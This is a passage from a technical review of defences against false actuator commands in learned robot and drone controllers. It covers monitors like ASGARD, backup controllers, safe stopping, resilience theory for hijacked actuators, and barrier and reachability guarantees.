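The paper calls the combined attack a worst case, but that attack used much smaller biases for pitch, thrust and gain than the separate attacks did. A combined attack with the full range of biases on every command could do more damage. The paper does not say how many missions each percentage is based on, so it is hard to judge how precise these figures are.

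Its measure of drift is also difficult to interpret. A mission succeeds if the drone comes within 5 metres of its waypoint, yet every controller averaged between 0.16 and 0.61 metres from the waypoint during an attack. ARMOR averaged 0.37 metres in the test where it crashed every time, about the same as the 0.39 metres ASGARD averaged under the roll attack, where it completed 94% of missions. Success and crash rates are therefore better measures of each controller's performance.

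Salehi and Pattabiraman also trained the system on attacks against one command and tested it on the other three.

| Trained on | Tested on | ARMOR completed | ASGARD completed | ASGARD crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 18% | 80% | 12% |
| Pitch | Thrust | 50% | 60% | 6% |
| Pitch | Gain | 80% | 91% | 5% |
| Gain | Pitch | 16% | 44% | 10% |
| Gain | Roll | 14% | 81% | 18% |
| Gain | Thrust | 64% | 96% | 0% |

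ASGARD did better than ARMOR in every case, but the benefit was uneven. When trained only on gain attacks, ASGARD completed fewer than half of the missions under pitch attacks. Training without false pitch commands does little to teach a monitor to correct them, because passing the pitch command through is always correct during that training.

In another test, the bias on the roll command grew gradually, continuously or in regular steps. ASGARD completed every mission, while ARMOR crashed in every one. Salehi and Pattabiraman call these attacks stealthy, but neither kind adjusts to the monitor's responses. An attacker with a copy of the system could search for biases that the monitor corrects badly, as the methods described earlier search for a policy's weaknesses.

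The researchers conclude that ARMOR fails mainly because it has no correction stage. That is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate this cause. A policy could in principle learn to offset the bias in its own commands. ARMOR's training under these attacks was also unstable, and it reached a lower reward after 10 million steps than ASGARD did in under 2 million. The comparison omits the policies that Tessler and colleagues and Nie and colleagues trained specifically against disturbed commands, as well as a learned correction like the one Fei and colleagues used.

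### Would recomputing the command work as well?

Salehi and Pattabiraman do not compare their monitor with an obvious alternative, running the policy again. They assume that the encoder, the policy and the monitor sit in read-only memory, where the attacker cannot change them. The monitor is trained to reproduce the policy's command. If the policy's inputs are also intact, the drone could instead recompute that command just before the actuators need it and discard the stored copy.

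If a policy always gives the same output for the same input, running it again on the original input would restore the original command exactly, no matter which channels the attacker had altered or by how much. A policy that chooses its commands with some randomness would need to use its average output or repeat the same random draw. This takes one more pass through the policy network, which replaces the monitor's own calculation.

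The monitor receives the same 15 numbers that the policy uses to calculate its command, and the predicted next state is also calculated from those numbers. The monitor could therefore learn to reproduce the policy's output and ignore the received command entirely. With the monitor, 67% of missions succeeded under the combined attack, which suggests that its corrections are not exact, although the paper gives no success rate without attacks. A monitor would be more useful if the policy ran on another computer and its inputs were unavailable near the motors, but this monitor needs those inputs too.

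Neither approach protects against an attacker who overwrites the command after it has been corrected. Read-only memory protects the monitor's program and weights, but the monitor's output changes at every step and must stay in writable memory until the actuator reads it. An attacker who can overwrite the policy's command may be able to overwrite the corrected one too. Salehi and Pattabiraman say only that the monitor's position shortens the time available for tampering. Preventing it would require running the monitor or the second calculation next to the motor drive, on hardware that the attacker cannot reach.

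Restoring the command also does not help when a motor is worn or a propeller is broken. ASGARD's tests all ran in simulation on one model of quadcopter, and the paper leaves real hardware for future work. On a real drone, delays and gusts could make the encoder mistake ordinary movement for an attack and lead the monitor to alter a correct command.

### Switching to a backup controller

A backup controller only has to keep the robot safe or finish the task acceptably, not reconstruct the intended command, so it can be simpler than the policy and easier to check. *CyFence* (2025), a paper on protecting controllers with a secure area of the processor, recommends a second controller that takes over when the first one's output leaves a range calculated from its mathematical model. In one example, an attacker changes a controller's proportional gain (Kp) and the output leaves that range.

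*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested automatic switching from a vehicle's conventional controller to a learned backup network on drones and ground vehicles. The network imitates the conventional controller but is less sensitive to false sensor readings. A cumulative-sum test tracks the gap between the two controllers' outputs over time. If the accumulated total passes a threshold, the backup takes over until the gap is close to zero.

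Under large sensor attacks in simulation, the vehicles completed 25 of 30 missions, compared with four for the best alternative. However, this design would need changes to handle false motor commands. If an attacker alters the command after both controllers have calculated theirs, the two outputs may still agree, in which case the system would not switch to the backup. Even if it did switch, the backup's command would pass through the same corrupted memory or wire. The backup therefore needs its own route to the motors and a trigger that measures what the robot does.

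False alarms can make a backup more dangerous than no backup. Dash and colleagues flew 30 missions without an attack for each of four methods and counted the unnecessary switches to the backup.

| Method | Missions with an unnecessary switch | Missions that failed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Control Invariants | 7 | 7 |
| Savior | 4 | 4 |
| Software-sensor recovery | 6 | 3 |
| PID-Piper | 3 | 0 |

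Dash and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero for their method because they count only the false alarms that made a mission fail. By the usual definition, the rate is three in 30. The result still shows that the harm from a false alarm depends on the quality of the backup. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Control Invariants and Savior, which were built only to detect attacks. The researchers extended each one to recovery by handing control to its detection model.

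Even rare false alarms can cause crashes, because each one hands control to the backup. If a detector raised a false alarm every two hours, as the tests in the worked system do, and the backup crashed the drone one time in ten, false alarms would cause a crash about every 20 hours of flight. A backup makes sense only if attacks and faults would otherwise cause crashes more often than that.

### Stopping safely

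Stopping requires the least knowledge of the attack, but the robot needs a safe way to stop. *CyFence* notes that a fixed response suits a car's anti-lock brakes, since stopping the car is always the right response. For cooperative robots, where the best response changes with the task, the paper suggests shutting the system down. A flying drone has to land instead, which it can do only if it still has enough control to descend.

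In the surgical robot that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, a separate safety processor controls brakes that engage when the power is off. The main software sends this processor a regular signal to show that all is well. If a command fails the software's checks, the software stops sending the signal and the processor halts the robot. However, the software checks each torque before the point where the attack altered it, so the signal can continue while the motors receive false commands.

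When one predictive detector raises an alarm, it can either block the command and trigger an emergency stop, or replace the command with one that holds the robot in its last safe state. Detection and response both have to fit within the robot's one-millisecond control cycle.

An attacker may want the robot to stop. Alemzadeh and colleagues showed that malicious software could reload each time the robot started and trigger an emergency stop on every run, leaving the surgical team without a usable robot. An unnecessary stop in the middle of an operation can also harm the patient, so the detector would need a lower false-alarm rate than in the tests described earlier before it could stop the robot automatically.

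A system can reduce unnecessary stops by trying to recover first, as *ActFovea* (2026) does with vision-language-action models. When the robot's actions drifted from their intended course, ActFovea raised the success rate from 83.1% to 90.1%, recovering about 73% of the performance lost to the drift. With clipping and smoothing, a much simpler response, the robot completed 70.4% of tasks under the same kind of disturbance. When old camera images replaced the live ones for a long period, ActFovea stopped trying to recover, reduced the number of commands the robot could execute without fresh information, and then ended the attempt safely.

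## What can be guaranteed when an actuator misbehaves?

Unlike a test, a guarantee covers every disturbance within stated limits, including those no one has tried. The hardware sets some of those limits for every controller, learned or not, because training can't help if the working actuators are too weak to cancel the effect of one that an attacker controls.

### What no controller can overcome

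Suppose three equal actuators can each add between −1 and 1 to a vehicle's speed at every step. With all three working, the speed can change by up to 3 per step. If one fails, the other two can still change it by up to 2. If an attacker hijacks one and makes it push the wrong way, one of the others has to cancel it, which leaves only 1. A hijacked actuator therefore reduces the possible change by twice as much as a failed one. With only two actuators, a hijacked one can cancel the other completely, leaving the controller unable to change the speed.

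In 2021, after the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired the module's thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters counteracted them until Nauka ran out of fuel. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) studies such failures, in which an actuator may produce any output within its normal range.

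A vehicle that can still reach its target after an actuator fails may take much longer. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators*, measure this slowdown by comparing the shortest possible times to reach the target before and after the failure, assuming the hostile actuator produces the worst possible output. In the example above, changing the speed by 30 takes 10 steps with all three actuators working, 15 with one dead and 30 with one hostile.

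### The general condition

Bouvier and Ornik write the motion of a linear system as

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Cw

where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, u contains the commands to the working actuators and w contains the outputs of the hostile ones. The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself. The control that remains after cancelling any hostile output is the set

Z = { z : the working actuators can produce z − Cw for every possible w }

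In the three-actuator example, the two working actuators together can produce anything from −2 to 2, and the hostile actuator can produce anything from −1 to 1, so Z runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose Z contains at least a small push in every direction of the state. The controller can then bring the system to rest from any starting point if and only if none of the system's natural motions grows exponentially. Reaching every target also requires that none of these motions fades, because a limited push cannot hold a system arbitrarily far from where it naturally settles.

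On most machines Z covers only some directions, because a motor changes velocity directly but position only through velocity. In that case, Bouvier and Ornik add two requirements. The pushes in Z, combined with the system's own motion, must be able to influence every part of the state, and there must be no natural motion that the controller can push in only one direction.

The worked system from earlier sections, x' = 1.2x + u, fails the condition because its deviation grows by 20% per step. Even with a healthy motor, it cannot recover from a deviation of 5 or more. A smaller guarantee is still possible. For example, three equal actuators could share the command limit of 1, each contributing between −1/3 and 1/3.

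| Actuators | Control left | Recoverable deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Three working | 1 | Below 5 |
| Two working, one dead | 2/3 | Below 3.33 |
| Two working, one hostile | 1/3 | Below 1.67 |
| One working, one hostile | 0 | None |

The fighter jet that Bouvier and Ornik simulated has the same limitation. Its nine-state model, which is accurate only near steady flight, includes motions that grow on their own. The other controls could cancel any single hostile actuator except the two that steer the engine's thrust, because each of those affects yaw or pitch more than all the other actuators combined. With one hostile control surface on the right wing, the jet could still change its roll rate by up to 1.2 radians per second within 0.2 seconds.

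Spare actuators are necessary but not always enough. In *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, Bouvier and Ornik (2020) study systems that move only when an actuator acts, and they limit the total energy of the controller and the attacker rather than their output at each moment. They prove that such a system needs more actuators than state variables to survive losing any one actuator to an attacker. Two equally strong actuators controlling one speed meet this requirement, but an attacker who takes over one can cancel the other.

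A quadrotor has no spare rotors. As explained earlier, it needs a maximum thrust of at least twice its weight to hover with one rotor stopped. If an attacker instead runs the front rotor at full power, the rear rotor has to match it to keep the drone level, and together they produce half the maximum thrust. A drone whose maximum thrust is more than twice its weight would climb, even with the other two rotors off. Such a drone therefore can't guarantee a level hover when an attacker controls a rotor, although it could tilt to point some of the thrust sideways.

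### Does the controller see the hostile output?

These results mostly assume a sensor on every actuator, so the controller can measure what the hostile one is doing now, but not what it will do next. Robust control, the usual theory for unknown disturbances, doesn't assume this, so it has to account for every possible disturbance at once and usually requires the disturbances to be much smaller than the commands.

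In the three-actuator example, a controller that sees the hostile output immediately can hold the speed exactly. If the information arrives three steps late, the attacker can move the speed by up to 3 before the correction begins. Bouvier, Panag and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators*, give a general bound on the remaining error for linear systems:

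ρ = (c/μ)(e^{μT} − 1)

Here c is the largest hostile push, T is the time before the controller can cancel it, and μ is the limit on how fast an error can grow by itself. As μ approaches zero, the bound approaches cT.

Delay can also remove the guarantee completely. In the worked example with three actuators, a hostile push grows by 20% per step until the controller responds. The two working actuators can still cancel the push after three steps, when it is 1.73 times its original size, but not after four steps (80 milliseconds at 50 Hz), when it is 2.07 times its original size.

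Bouvier and colleagues applied their theory to a simulated 600 kg spacecraft that inspects a satellite using five thrusters. If an attacker takes over one particular thruster, the spacecraft can still follow its planned path. After counteracting that thruster, it has about 850 times the control the path requires. If an attacker takes over any of the other four, the spacecraft cannot follow the path, because the remaining thrusters have no thrust left in some directions.

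The spacecraft turns as it moves, so its equations are nonlinear. Bouvier and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of nonlinear systems, enough leftover control guarantees success when there is no delay. It is not yet known whether too little always means failure for these systems. *Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends the work to nonlinear systems that must reach a target within a fixed time, and again demonstrates it on a simulated fighter jet.

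### What can be proved about a learned policy?

The theory above shows that a suitable controller exists, but not that a particular neural network is one. Researchers use three main methods to prove properties of the network itself or of a filter placed after it.

| Method | Guarantee | Model needed | Disturbance allowed | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | The error shrinks on average | A simulator for training | Attacks for which the trained function meets its conditions | Six-state satellite, simulated |
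| Barrier filter | The robot stays in a safe region | Equations of motion, or a learned substitute | Up to a chosen size | 36-state quadruped, with a learned barrier |
| Reachability analysis | The state stays within computed limits for a set time | Equations of motion and the policy's network | Up to a chosen size | Nine-state jet, without a learned policy |

### Training with a Lyapunov function

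A Lyapunov function, L, assigns a number to each state, like a measure of energy. If L is zero only at the target and falls at every step, the system must approach the target. In the worked system, L = x² meets these conditions because the policy u = −0.7x halves the deviation at each step, which cuts L to a quarter.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks*, train the policy and this function together. An attacker adds false data to the command, and the policy tries to follow a reference model that has no attack. The cost at each step, C, is the squared distance between the real state and the reference state. The network that normally estimates future reward instead estimates future cost, and it also serves as L. The proof needs two conditions:

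- L must stay between two fixed multiples of C, so that α₁C ≤ L ≤ α₂C.
- L must fall on average by at least βC at each step.

After k steps, the expected squared error is then at most a constant times σ^k, where σ = 1 − β/α₂. In the experiments β was 0.1, so if α₂ were 2, this bound would shrink by 5% per step.

The proof holds only if such a function can be learned. Training penalises increases in L in sampled data, but it does not check every state. The result is therefore a guarantee only if someone verifies both conditions separately.

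The conditions also cannot hold for all constant attacks at once. The policy receives only the current state and the reference state, so, like the memoryless policies described earlier, it cannot keep the system at its target under every constant attack. The conditions can hold for an attack that fades as the system approaches its target.

Wu and colleagues tested a simulated satellite with false torques that were constant (up to 5 newton-metres), varied with time, or depended on the satellite's orientation. The learned policy kept the satellite closer to its target than a PD controller did. It did best against the orientation-dependent attack, which fades near the target. The researchers suggest that the attacks used in training may explain this.

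The PD controller was a weak baseline because it has no integral action. With its gain of 45, a constant torque of 5 leaves an offset of about 0.11 radians, or 6 degrees.

The other test used a single-joint arm with a 10 kg load. The false command removed half of the PD controller's damping. By the paper's equations, the arm would still settle if the controller ran continuously, but its swings barely fade when the controller updates every 0.2 seconds. A PD controller with more frequent updates might therefore have settled the arm. Wu and colleagues trained ten policies for each system and chose the best. They warn that the method can fail in situations that did not occur in training.

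### Safety filters with a margin

A barrier function, h, is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. A safety filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while preventing h from falling below zero. Muraccioli and colleagues placed such a filter between a humanoid's policy and its motors. An error that enters after the filter can still push the robot out of the safe region, so the filter must leave a margin for it.

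Suppose the worked system must keep its deviation at or below 2. When the deviation is 2, a filter without a margin allows a command of −0.4, since 1.2 × 2 − 0.4 = 2. If an error then adds 0.1 to the command, the deviation rises to 2.1. A filter with a margin of 0.1 uses a limit of 1.9 instead and requires a command of −0.5, so the same error leaves the deviation at 2.

Because commands are limited to between −1 and 1, the margin can be at most 0.6. Any larger error could push the system past 2 even when the filter commands −1. A dead motor exceeds this limit because it removes the whole command, and the deviation grows to 2.4.

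The same calculation works for systems with many motors. If the state s follows ṡ = f(s) + g(s)(a + δ), and δ is no longer than ε, the filter requires

∇h · (f + ga) ≥ −κh + ε‖∇h g‖

The left side is the rate at which h would change without a disturbance. The term −κh lets h fall quickly far from the edge but not at the edge. The last term is the largest amount by which the disturbance can reduce the rate. The guarantee holds only if f and g are accurate, δ stays within its assumed limit, and every safe state has at least one allowed command that satisfies the inequality.

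Kolathaya and Ames studied a related property, input-to-state safety, in which a disturbance may push the system outside the safe region, but only by a limited amount. In the worked example, the filter without a margin has this property because the deviation never exceeds 2.1. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) cites their work and is about drones whose limited acceleration restricts what a filter can do.

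### How close are these filters to full legged robots?

Writing a barrier function by hand for a whole legged robot is difficult, so recent methods learn one. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) trained a neural barrier for a simulated Unitree Go2 with 36 state variables. Against a learned adversary, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with a filter based on this barrier, compared with 16% of trials without a filter. It also kept moving forward, while an alternative filter prevented meaningful progress.

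This is strong test evidence but not a proof, because the network only approximates a valid barrier. After fifty successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. All the filters faced the same adversary, which had trained against a range of controllers. A new adversary trained only against the finished filter could do more harm.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests a filter on a Go2 robot jumping across a 25-centimetre gap, in simulation and on hardware. The filter adjusts the walking policy's twelve joint targets so that the robot can cross, land and remain safe afterwards. In simulation, an adversary pushed the torso with up to 30 newtons. Over 1,000 episodes per filter, the method succeeded significantly more often than filters that only avoided danger or only aimed to reach the far side.

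Other guarantees allow a small probability of failure. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) used 5,000 steps of recorded data to estimate how a slanted, slippery ramp disturbed a real Go2. Four of five runs with its filter succeeded. The robot consistently left the safe region without a filter or with one that ignored disturbances. Five runs are too few to measure the success rate precisely. An attacker could also choose disturbances unlike any in the recorded data.

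The gap-jumping and ramp experiments disturbed the robot's body, not its motor commands. Their margins would cover a false command only if its effect stayed within the disturbances those margins allow for. Unlike a push on the torso, which leaves all twelve motors working, a dead knee motor takes away part of what the filter relies on to recover.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates the states a system could reach from a set of starting states under every allowed disturbance. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the system is safe for the period covered.

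In the worked system, suppose the deviation starts between −1 and 1 and the disturbance is at most 0.1 in magnitude. With the policy u = −0.7x, the next deviation is 0.5x + δ, so it lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The limits shrink to ±0.4 one step later and eventually approach ±0.2.

A neural network makes this calculation harder because its output is not a simple multiple of x. A crude analysis bounds the output separately from the state. In this example, 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and u lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Adding these and the disturbance gives limits of ±2 after one step and ±3.9 after two, although the real deviation shrinks. The limits grow because the analysis includes impossible combinations, such as a large positive deviation with a large positive command. Useful methods must track how the command depends on the state, which takes more computation as the network and the number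 of state variables grow.

In their fighter-jet study, Bouvier and Ornik got more precise limits by using more computation. They divided 0.2 seconds into steps and calculated which roll rates the jet could certainly reach at a roll angle of zero. The range was ±0.37 radians per second with two steps, ±0.42 with five and ±0.43 with twenty. These are inner limits, which show what a controller can achieve. A safety proof for a fixed policy needs outer limits, which include everything that could happen.

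On a four-legged robot, the analysis must also track which feet are on the ground. There are 16 possible combinations, each with different equations of motion. A small set of starting states can soon lead to several combinations, and the analysis must follow each one. Proving that a policy survives one short disturbance is therefore more realistic than proving that it can walk indefinitely with a motor controlled by an attacker.

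### Guarantees for observations and for actions

Some certificates limit how much a policy's output can change when its sensor readings are slightly wrong, but they don't limit the effect of altering the command after the policy outputs it. For example, a policy that always outputs zero is robust to false observations. In the worked system, however, a single false command would start a deviation that grows by 20% per step, and this policy would never correct it.

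A guarantee for disturbed actions can also cover disturbed observations if the policy has no memory. With u = −0.7x, a sensor error of 0.1 changes the command by 0.07, so any proof that holds for action disturbances of 0.07 also covers that sensor error. A guarantee for disturbed observations may not cover disturbed actions, because when a command is already at its limit, a small sensor error may not change it, but an actuator fault can still remove it.

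The earlier bound on lost return applies directly to disturbed actions, but it does not rule out a fall. A certificate that rules out falls must cover the robot's motion as well as the network, and it must allow for errors that enter after the last check on the command.
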